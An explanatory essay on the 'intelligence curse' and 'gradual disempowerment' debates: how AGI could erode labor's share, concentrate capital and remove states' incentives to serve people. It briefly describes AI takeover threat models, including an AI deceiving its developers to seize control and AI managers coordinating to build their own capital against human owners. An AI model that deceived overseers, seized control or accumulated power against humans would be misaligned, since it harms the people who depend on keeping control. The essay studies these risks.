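# Capital, Labor and Gradual Disempowerment After AGI: The Essays of December 2024 to 2025

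## What are the three texts, and what do they assume about AI and work?

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over society, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over roles that people now fill. It is part of a wider debate about what would happen to ordinary people's income and political influence after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Much of that debate goes back to an essay, a research paper and a series of essays from the winter and spring of 2024–25. All three texts argue that most people could lose their power without any AI rebelling, because their power depends largely on others needing their work.

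### The texts and their authors

The first text, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024), appeared on 28 December 2024. It argued that AI able to do nearly all paid work would make it easier than ever to buy results with money, while most people would lose the main thing they have to bargain with. L Rudolf L is the pen name of Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge. Many readers took the essay for a complaint about inequality between rich and poor, so Laine later added a note at the top to correct them. He wrote that his main point was that society would have less incentive to care about humans once production depended mostly on other things, and that existing powers would become harder to dislodge.

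Luke Drago worked in the same office building. He told the Limitless Podcast that the two had been talking since OpenAI announced its o3 model, when AGI began to look perhaps five years away. In the first days of January 2025, Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* named the problem and argued that states and companies that earn their income from AI would lose their incentive to invest in people, much as some oil states have.

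*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a more academic paper, followed on 28 January. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need human participation, and that incremental progress in AI could remove that need. Jan Kulveit works at Charles University in Prague. His co-authors are Raymond Douglas of Telic Research, Nora Ammann of the British research funder ARIA, Deger Turan of the forecasting platform Metaculus, and the computer scientists David Krueger (University of Montreal) and David Duvenaud (University of Toronto). They presented a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

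On 24 April L Rudolf L (2025) announced a seven-chapter series, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, in which Drago and Laine (2025) combine their earlier essays into one argument. A reworked version of Laine's essay is chapter three. The series also forecasts how AI would replace companies' staff, starting with the most junior, and proposes a program for preventing the outcome it describes. Drago says the January versions lacked such a program.

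The texts make different assumptions about AI progress. Laine supposes that AI does the vast majority of today's paid tasks better, faster or cheaper than people, so that human work on them has almost no market value. Laine calls this labor-replacing AI. Drago gives AGI a more than 90% chance of arriving within one to twenty years and expects the outcome to be fixed one to five years after such systems become widely available. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that machines keep becoming the more competitive choice in one role after another. Their argument doesn't depend on a date or a leap in capability.

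### Labor, capital and who gets paid

Laine uses "labor" to mean human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. "Capital" means the things people have built for use in production, such as factories, data centers and software, and the money that can pay for them. AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labor, as when a data center running software does what an employee used to do.

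The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital. Statisticians compute a sector's labor share by dividing its workers' pay by its output at current prices, as explained in the notes to the *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the US economy, where labor has received about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn most of their money by working and spend it on what they want, so human abilities drive most of supply and human wants drive most of demand. If people stop earning wages, they will also stop spending, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

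The 60% figure is out of date. The official labor share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the share for nonfarm businesses falling from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% for decades before it began to decline in 2001.

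Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

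The 60%, 52.8% and 49.6% figures come from series that measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. Still, Kulveit and colleagues' description of labor's share as "remarkably stable" no longer fits. The fall started in 2001, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, dates the record low to before the AI boom had properly begun and cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

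### How wages could rise and then collapse

Drago and Laine use a model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) to explain why AI would push labor's share of income toward zero when two centuries of machinery did not.

Korinek and Suh break human work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks low, while walking over uneven ground ranks high, even though it feels effortless. People can do all of the tasks, but machines can do only those below a frontier that rises as computing improves. The tasks are complements, which means production needs all of them and a surplus of one makes up only poorly for a shortage of another.

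Moving the frontier affects wages in two ways. It raises them because plentiful machines take on more of the work, which increases output and makes the people doing the remaining tasks a bottleneck. It also lowers them because displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until they are no longer a bottleneck. The first effect is larger early on, but the second eventually overtakes it.

An invented economy with 100 workers and 400 machines makes this concrete. A machine is exactly as good as a worker at any task it can do at all. Let *a* be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With overall productivity set at 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (the value in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and a measure of how easily one task stands in for another), their equations reduce to:

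output = 1 / (*a*²/400 + (1 − *a*)²/100)

wage = (output × (1 − *a*) / 100)²

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage per worker | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 320 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 400 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 471 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 500 | 1.00 | 20% |

The wage peaks at about 2.6, when 55% of tasks are automated. At 80% it is back where it started, although output has grown fivefold and a fifth of all tasks still need a human. The 400 machines now cover 80% of the tasks and the 100 workers cover the other 20%, so there are five machines or five workers for each percentage point of tasks. Because workers are no scarcer than machines, nobody has a reason to pay more for a worker than for a machine.

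If the frontier stops at 80% and the owners build more machines, the wage rises to about 2.8 with 800 machines, above its old peak, and to 6.25 with 1,600, because the fifth of the work that only humans can do has become the bottleneck again. If machines can do everything, 1,600 of them raise output to 1,700, but the wage stays at 1 and labor's share is about 6%.

Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling. In one of their examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labor and tasks that substitute less easily for one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% from a point near 83%. A worker in that economy could not tell from rising pay how close the drop was.

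They also simulate the race over time in four scenarios. In the first, 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, so automation is never complete. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. In the second, machines can do every task within 20 years, and wages grow slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated. In the third, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has built up. The 20-year and five-year timelines come from a guess by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, about when AGI would arrive.

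In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek notes that wages may decline under fast automation even if full automation never comes. If there are always some tasks left that only humans can do, the threshold under the simulations' parameter values is automating 18% of the remaining tasks per year. Wages eventually grow without limit if automation is slower than that, but end up stuck at the rate a machine earns if it is faster.

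The outcome then depends on how many tasks remain beyond machines, which nobody has measured. The argument for a limit is that the human brain has finite computing power, so there must be a limit to the tasks people can do. New technology has kept creating new jobs, which seems to contradict this, but Korinek and Suh answer that a new job is a new combination of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. If machines can already do those tasks, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

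Wages would also keep growing in the model if society reserved enough work for humans, such as that of priests and judges. Scarce land or minerals would instead stop wage growth. In a simulation where such a fixed resource takes 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine, whether or not the tail is endless.

Drago and Laine overstate the result when they cite this work as demonstrating that wages plummet "by default". Korinek and Suh offer their four scenarios as possibilities, and wages end up rising in two of them, one of which Drago and Laine mention under their chart. The model does support the claim that wages fall if machines come to do everything, or come to do nearly everything too quickly, and that wages can fall while the economy booms.

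### The objection from comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is economists' old answer to the fear that a better producer will leave a worse one with nothing to do. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or fix 50 software faults in an hour, and a person can manage one of either. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to fix a fault it could write two reports, while the person could write only one. Both sides therefore gain if the person fixes faults in exchange for the AI's reports. This holds however good the AI becomes, as long as its time is limited and its relative strengths differ from the person's.

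The problem is that the person's wage falls with the AI's rental price. If the AI rents for $1,000 an hour, using it to fix a fault costs $20, and the person can earn $20 an hour. If it rents for $1 an hour, the same fix costs two cents, and the person can earn only two cents an hour. Trade still leaves both sides better off, but the person can't live on two cents an hour unless food and housing have become as cheap as software.

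Matthew Barnett, whose analysis Drago and Laine summarize, gives three reasons to expect wages below subsistence. First, AI could add so many workers that capital becomes the constraint, which lowers the return to both human and AI labor. Second, fixed inputs such as land could take a growing share of output, as they did before industrialization, when most people lived near subsistence. Third, human workers need enough to buy food, while AI labor has no such minimum cost. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. The chance before 2045 is lower because Barnett thinks technology may continue to complement human work for a while even after AGI.

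Korinek and Suh's model cannot settle this because it does not include a cost of living. It also has a single representative household that supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. When that household loses its wages, it collects the machines' earnings instead, so nobody in the model goes hungry. A wage collapse leads to poverty or loss of power only when the people who lose their wages do not own the machines.

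### Forerunners, and the break with sudden takeover

Parts of the argument are older. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had suggested that once machines replace people as the most important resource, whoever holds resources at that moment could keep their share for a very long time. His "What failure looks like" (2019) described humans gradually losing control to systems that pursue measurable targets. The blogger Scott Alexander's "Ascended economy" (2016) imagined companies trading with one another with no humans involved. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018) analyzed "worker-replacing" technological change, a term Kulveit and colleagues adopt. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) imagined a "production web" in which automated firms serve each other and slowly use up what humans need to live.

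Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control gradually, without any AI seeking power. Managers, officials and consumers hand over one task after another because AI does it better, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't. Getting each AI to follow its designers' intentions is therefore not enough to remove the danger. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk has described a faster process, in which an AI, or many acting together, deceives its developers and then seizes control. Laine and Drago assume that some humans stay at the top, at least for a while, and worry about everyone below them.

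When *The Intelligence Curse* was announced on the forum LessWrong, readers used to stories of a faster AI catastrophe objected. One argued that an AI able to do every job could also make weapons, so it would be dangerous well before mass unemployment became the main worry. The same reader argued that laboratories racing to build superintelligence without understanding it would lose control of it. A defender of the series agreed that its concerns would not matter if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone in 2027, but replied that someone should prepare for the case where this doesn't happen. States may then compete through ever stronger AIs, with little need to spare the humans in the way.

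Another reader thought coups, propaganda and lobbying were more likely than economic weakness to take away people's power. The answer was that coups and lobbying get easier once people have no economic role, and that economic pressures, though usually slow, act quickly in a crisis or when change is fast. The reader countered that fast change and crises help coups at least as much. That seems right, and it leaves the two sides disagreeing more about which danger arrives first than about whether the economic one is real.

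## Would capital matter more, and would owning it protect people?

Laine argues that money will matter more than ever after AGI. Some people who expect AGI say that money won't matter then, because machines will make everything cheap.

### Why money would buy more

Even with plenty of money, hiring outstanding people is much harder than buying land or machinery. Laine's main example is the rocket company Blue Origin. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he started it in 2000, two years before SpaceX was founded. Blue Origin employs almost as many people as SpaceX (11,000 against 13,000), yet SpaceX is far ahead. One reader replied that SpaceX, with its investors, contracts and launch income, never had less money than Blue Origin. The Wright brothers may be a clearer example, since they ran a bicycle shop and still beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an airplane.

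Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognize before they succeed. Many also can't be hired, because an artist's vision or a founder's conviction would make them poor employees.

Laine admits that buyers may be no better at judging AIs than at judging people, but AIs can be copied. When a human researcher makes a breakthrough, everyone with money competes to hire that one person, whereas anyone who can pay for the computing power can run a copy of an AI that has made one. Competition among copies drives down the price, and developers train the AIs to accept whatever work a customer brings, within safety limits. A venture capital fund, which now has to find human founders, could instead pay for hundreds of start-ups run by AI.

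The same change closes off the careers through which people without money have gained wealth or influence. AI tools make it easier to start a company today, but Laine expects stronger AI to make human founders unnecessary. He thinks human achievement in the hard sciences will probably end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where success is easy to measure. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek had influence partly because genius was rare, which would no longer be true if AI produced large numbers of ideologies. Politics may be affected least, since most voters probably want a human in the job and politicians decide what AI is allowed to do.

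People without capital could still catch up if governments redistributed it. Laine doubts this will happen, citing *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel finds that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or plague, and almost never from deliberate policy. Governments racing to exploit AI would also have to court the owners of capital. Those who own a lot when labor-replacing AI arrives would therefore keep their advantage permanently. Countries' relative positions would become fixed too, and moving to a rich country would become harder, because rich countries admit immigrants mainly for their work.

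Scheidel's history supports only part of that conclusion, because inequality can stay high for centuries while particular families rise and fall. For today's ranking of rich and poor to last, current owners must also avoid squandering their wealth or losing it to newcomers. Much of the later debate has been about whether they can.

Laine describes three ways this could turn out. In the best, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, and is more static than any society before it. Everyone lives well, but anyone important owes their position to something they or a relative did before AGI, such as working at OpenAI. In a worse outcome, AI trillionaires with almost unlimited power form a permanent aristocracy, and the class below accepts this, as most of the feudal underclass did. In the worst, humanity goes extinct, possibly after a long period in which the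 pursuit of AI power crowds out human prosperity.

### Stasis more than poverty

Laine doesn't expect most people to go hungry if AI is strong enough. Suppose the US government does nothing for the rest of the world, but American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to foreigners. Laine calculates that after 16 doublings of that wealth, the gift would be worth about $500,000 for every person on Earth. Sixteen doublings multiply wealth by 65,536, so if the billionaires start with about $6 trillion, 1% of the result is roughly $4,000 trillion, or $500,000 each for 8 billion people.

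Sixteen doublings take eight years if wealth doubles every six months, but about 375 years if it grows by 3% a year. Laine accepts that material comfort could become a problem if growth is slower, or if the transition itself strips much of the world of power.

He worries most about a society in which nobody can change anything. He urges readers to attempt something ambitious while they still can, and says he will be sad if they take a job in quantitative finance instead. Many readers nevertheless took the essay as advice to save money. One objected that saving for after AGI is a bad plan, because moving from a cheap apartment to a nice house improves a life more than moving from half a planet to a whole one. Others answered that wealth would stay valuable to people whose goals grow with their means, such as those who want to live much longer or help others on a vast scale.

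Laine later called his opening about money "probably a confusing and misleading move" and said he wasn't really interested in whether anyone should save.

One reader objected to Laine's broad definition of capital, which covers data centers as well as money, and predicted that "capital" would become a useless category. A share in a power plant that supplies AI systems and a pile of dollars may be worth the same today but very different amounts later. The reader expected that when AI makes most results cheap to buy, value will move to whatever still limits production, and inequality will depend on who controls those bottlenecks. If the bottleneck is chips or electricity, Laine's argument still holds, but fewer owners of capital benefit. If it is something like a building permit or public trust, some people with little money could do well. The objection weakens the claim that today's rich will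 stay on top, but it gives no reason to think that most people would control a bottleneck.

Another reader pointed to Google, which had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2025 despite having invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and having its own chips, data centers and enormous cash reserves. Human researchers still mattered in that competition, so the example fits Laine's account of the present but doesn't test his forecast.

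### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a May 2024 blog post that owning capital would not keep humans in charge. He reposted it in January 2025 in response to the discussion of Laine's essay. He pointed to Europe's landowners, who had at most a minor role within 100 to 200 years of the Industrial Revolution, even in countries that had no political revolution. They had seemed ideally placed to benefit from industrialization because they held most of the capital and controlled politics, and factories, canals and railways needed huge investment.

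One cause was a change in the form of capital. Factories and supply chains earned much more than farmland, so industrialists who started small soon overtook the landowners. Landowners would have struggled to diversify, because most growth came from new firms in new sectors, many of which reinvested their own profits and needed little outside money. Investors have the same problem today, since an index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups.

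Some of the gains also went to the people who used the land. Landlords knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. They had little idea what a factory on the same land would earn, which let the industrialist keep much of the surplus. Industrialists were also scarce and had plenty of landowners to rent from. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up their own capital in the same way, by knowing more than their human investors about new kinds of business.

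If human owners lose 1% of their share to AIs in each round of growth, their holdings fall from the whole economy to half after 69 rounds. If they lose half their share each time, which is closer to Millidge's guess about real economies, they hold less than 1% after seven. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. This calculation assumes that humans never regain any of what they lose. If they also recovered 1% of the AIs' share each round, through taxes or sales, the two sides would eventually hold half each. The calculation also assumes that AIs can own property, which the law does not currently recognize.

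Millidge's remaining reason is that, even without a change in the law, humans might lose control of companies well before they lost their shares in them. Shareholders already struggle to direct the companies they own, because managers know the business better and have more reason to focus on it. AI managers would be faster and even better informed, and could coordinate with one another.

Millidge thinks humans could live in great abundance even as their share of the economy shrinks toward zero, just as a minor rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord several hundred years ago. But he argues that to keep control, humanity must prevent AI populations from emerging that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people.

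Laine and Millidge disagree about what happens to the owners of capital. Laine expects them to become unbeatable because they can buy all the talent that might have challenged them, while Millidge expects the talent they buy to challenge them.

Some readers drew the opposite lesson from this history, because the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this average counts only the surviving noble families. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the 18th century, about 2% of its population, and many families lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform. Nobody in the exchange had figures for how the whole class fared. Millidge's claim was about the nobles' power relative to everyone else, which could have fallen even if most of their heirs stayed rich.

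A better reply is that if developers learn to make AIs that are both competitive and fully loyal, owners will have managers who don't cheat them and advisers who understand the new sectors as well as any rival does. The aristocrats had no such help, and their position would have been very different if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. If the loyalty holds, this removes most of Millidge's reasons, but it protects only people who own something.

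### Inequality under full automation

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describe something close to an economy of loyal machines and human owners. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital was worth little without workers to use it, as a hammer is worth little without a hand to hold it. When the rich accumulated capital, they pushed returns down and wages up, which counteracted the growth in inequality.

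If machines can also supply the labor, returns no longer fall as capital accumulates, and the share of income that goes to owners rises toward 100%. Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put US income before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and public stock ownership above 0.9. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded stock held by households, and the bottom half own 1%.

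Poorer people also own the wrong kinds of assets to benefit from AI. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house is useless for building or running AI. The fastest-growing firms are often private and open only to large investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Differences in returns compound. If two equal fortunes grow at 20% and 15% a year, the first will be more than eight times the size of the second after 50 years. In the past, new entrepreneurs overtook old money and heirs wasted their inheritance. When machines that somebody owns do the work of entrepreneurs, only wasteful heirs will still erode old fortunes, and trusts can restrain them. This supplies the step missing from Laine's argument about frozen positions. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up,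 because those countries have caught up by putting underused workers to work with imported equipment.

Their remedy is a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital. A tax in one country would drive investment abroad, and faster growth would speed this up. At a return of 5% a year, an investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one. At a return of 100%, this takes no more than a year. Taxing land and minerals avoids this problem, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. The authors accept that limiting inequality with a capital tax would slow growth.

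The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%. For it to reach 100% while people still earn something, capital must grow without limit, so new machines must always earn enough to cover their loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes that harder by making last year's machines obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, returns must stay above 33% forever. He notes that Séb Krier, another critic, also thinks a zero-labor economy is possible only under very specific conditions.

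Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying the tax on capital income. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 50% tax means that an investment must earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 4% and 8%. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax doesn't solve this, because savers can still spend their money instead of investing it.

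This is a serious problem during the decades when most people still live on wages, which is the period Albrecht has in mind. It matters less once wages are a tiny part of income, because people then have little to lose from lower wages and can gain from the tax revenue. High inequality also doesn't require capital's share to reach 100%. At 80%, with stocks distributed as they are now, most people would depend on a small part of national income. Albrecht cites another economist, Basil Halperin, who points out that governments could tax consumption or land instead of capital. In a later note, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, could be more efficient, but it would not stop ownership from concentrating.

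Other critics reject the premise that humans will own the capital. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, citing Millidge in a comment under the essay, predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. The co-author also disputed Trammell and Patel's suggestion that ordinary people could keep political power because they could still cause great damage, for instance with biological weapons, objecting that such weapons threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi complained more generally that economists debating AI futures often leave key assumptions unstated, including some that are false or absurd.

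### What would stay scarce

People might keep earning a good living without owning capital if buyers still wanted things made or done by humans. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls such work the relational sector. It includes nurses, teachers and therapists as well as artists. A machine might do nearly all of a doctor's tasks while patients still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis.

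In *What will be scarce?*, Imas compares the change to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent more on other things. In experiments Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bidding on art prints valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Imas claims that labor's share of income will stay substantial, but not that it will hold steady.

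Trammell had set out the best case for this view before arguing against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and *L* the amount of human-made goods, and let satisfaction be

10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

This person can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human-made goods. But each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the last, and prices depend on the value of the last unit. With *L* fixed at 1, labor receives 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when it is 5 and 99% when it is 10, because machines then produce so much that another unit of their output is worth almost nothing.

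Trammell thinks the flaw in this argument is that it assumes a fixed list of goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. AI could invent new products faster than people tire of the old ones. Human services also take up the customer's time, so even a free concert loses its appeal if something better is on that evening.

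Imas answers that singers are too narrow a comparison, because care, education, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. But we can't conclude much from that number, since many of those jobs exist partly because no machine can yet do the work. Nobody knows how much patients or parents would pay for a human once a machine was just as good. Art prints are a poor guide, because buyers of art have always cared who made it.

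When Patel interviewed the two economists in June 2026, Imas called for such data and declined to forecast. Trammell still thought labor's share would probably fall, but said it could go either way. They disagreed more about the very rich. One argument was that people who never tire of accumulating save the most, so they may end up with most of the wealth, and they have little use for baristas or therapists if robots can build their data centers. Imas replied that most people accumulate for status and eventually spend, as earlier tycoons did on libraries. He conceded that the argument works for people who accumulate for its own sake, and had no answer to the possibility that a few of them could end up with most of the wealth.

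Patel, Imas and Trammell also discussed Millidge's point about spreading investments. Patel doubted that Nigeria owns much of Anthropic or the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, and thought holding the S&P 500 would not be enough. Imas said it depends on whether AI turns out like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, or like social media, where the platforms kept them. Trammell was more hopeful, because private firms make up well under 20% of the combined market value of US companies, excluding the smallest, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon.

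He added that if machines become productive enough to replace most workers, returns will probably be so high, or prices will fall so fast, that even small savings will buy a lot. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

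## Would states and companies stop investing in people?

People who own too little to live on would depend on what governments and companies chose to do for them. Drago and Laine doubt they would do much. They argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and bureaucracies that command large resources, look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes or work, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting.

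A government that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, which gives it a reason to build schools, keep the courts honest and let people start businesses. Silicon Valley companies gave engineers free meals and did their laundry because the engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor. Once AI does nearly all paid work, governments and companies get their money from AI systems and from the land, energy and computing power those systems need, so spending on people no longer brings a return. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

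Laine's essay of December 2024 gives three reasons why states have come to care much more about their people over the past few centuries. Enlightenment thinkers put the individual at the center of politics. Growing wealth and better technology made it affordable to help the poor, which would have bankrupted a pre-industrial state. And states needed educated, prosperous and fairly free citizens to compete with each other. AI should add to the wealth, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict, but it would end the need for such citizens in order to compete. How much this loss matters depends on how much of the past improvement came from that need, which Laine doesn't estimate.

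A common reply is that some jobs will survive because people want a human to do them. Drago and Laine agree that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but they worry that nobody with money would have a reason to fund the school.

Another reply is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Drago and Laine point out that many governments are already deep in debt, and that growth fast enough to fund a widespread UBI may not come until there are general-purpose robots. They also think the recipients would have nothing to bargain with, so the payments would last only as long as the people in charge felt generous. Those people would have a reason to stop, because the tax would fall largely on AI companies, and a state that imposed it could fall behind one that didn't.

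In a functioning democracy, a UBI would rest on votes as well as goodwill, and voting is on Drago and Laine's own list of reasons to care about people. Retired people pay little tax on work, yet democracies give them large pensions, partly because they vote. They are an imperfect precedent, since current workers expect to retire too and the state still needs those workers. But the intelligence curse would take hold in a functioning democracy only if votes stopped constraining governments. Showing that this would happen requires a further argument, like the one Kulveit and colleagues make about tax, police and law.

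### Emptying the company from the bottom

Drago and Laine expect the change to start in large white-collar companies. These are shaped like pyramids, with many junior employees and few senior ones, and they hire graduates every year to replace the people who move up or leave.

Imagine an AI system in 2030 that completes any task 20% faster and 10% better than a company's junior employees. It costs $10,000 a year to do one employee's work, a saving of at least 80%. A laptop made an analyst more productive but couldn't do the analysis. This system can, and after a year's trial the company finds that human involvement slows it down. Even a chief executive who likes the junior staff must worry about competitors who replace theirs. Drago and Laine predict six stages, which they call pyramid replacement:

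1. Companies hire fewer entry-level employees but dismiss hardly anyone.
2. Entry-level hiring stops, and hiring one level up shrinks fast.
3. The entry-level layer disappears, often through layoffs after a recession or a bad quarter, and AI begins to take over management work.
4. AI performs almost every role.
5. Only the top executives remain, and they direct a large number of AI agents.
6. The boards of a few companies decide that AI would do better than the executives too, which leaves no human staff.

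Drago and Laine call the last stage their most speculative. They think taste, long-term planning and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead of AI for years. Regulation, unions, skeptical managers and weak competition could slow the whole process. It would also be uneven, with software engineers replaced before other people of the same rank, and senior staff lasting longer in businesses that depend on prestige or personal relationships.

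Studies from 2025 found something like the first stage in some American jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP payroll records covering millions of workers. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks that hit a whole company at once. Employment of software developers in that age group fell by nearly 20%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

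Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 285,000 American companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, while senior employment did not. The decline came mainly from adopters hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing them. This is close to what Drago and Laine predicted.

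Other causes could explain part of the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline when they left out technology companies, so over-hiring there can't fully explain it. But the decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, before most companies had done much with AI. Early adopters may also differ from other companies in ways that affect whom they hire.

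In Denmark, by contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%, even though many workers used AI chatbots. The study surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records. An average across all ages could hide a fall in hiring of young workers. All three studies describe how employers responded to the AI of 2022 to 2025, so we can't tell from them whether the later stages will follow.

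Cutting junior hiring is also a gamble. If AI stalls before it can do managers' work, a company that stopped training juniors will have nobody to promote and will have to start hiring again.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. Drago and Laine list these human and organizational obstacles as caveats but expect competition to overcome them. Both groups think AI is much better at work whose results are easy to check than at open-ended work, so a company could pass through the first two stages quickly and then spend a long time in the third. That would give governments time to respond, but it wouldn't restore anyone's bargaining power if the later stages came.

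### What oil states show

Drago and Laine base their predictions of what governments would do on rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing their citizens' work. Such countries often have slower growth, more poverty or worse government, a pattern known as the resource curse. They argue that AGI resembles oil because it takes huge investment to develop, a few organizations will control it, and it can bring in money without most people's help. They add that it could be worse than oil because it doesn't run out and could replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs.

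Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They say the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' accounts start to look like those of these three countries. But Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have similar shares and very different governments, so the share by itself is a poor warning sign.

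Oil states differ from one another just as much. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. Oman built one of the region's better welfare systems, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed in abject poverty.

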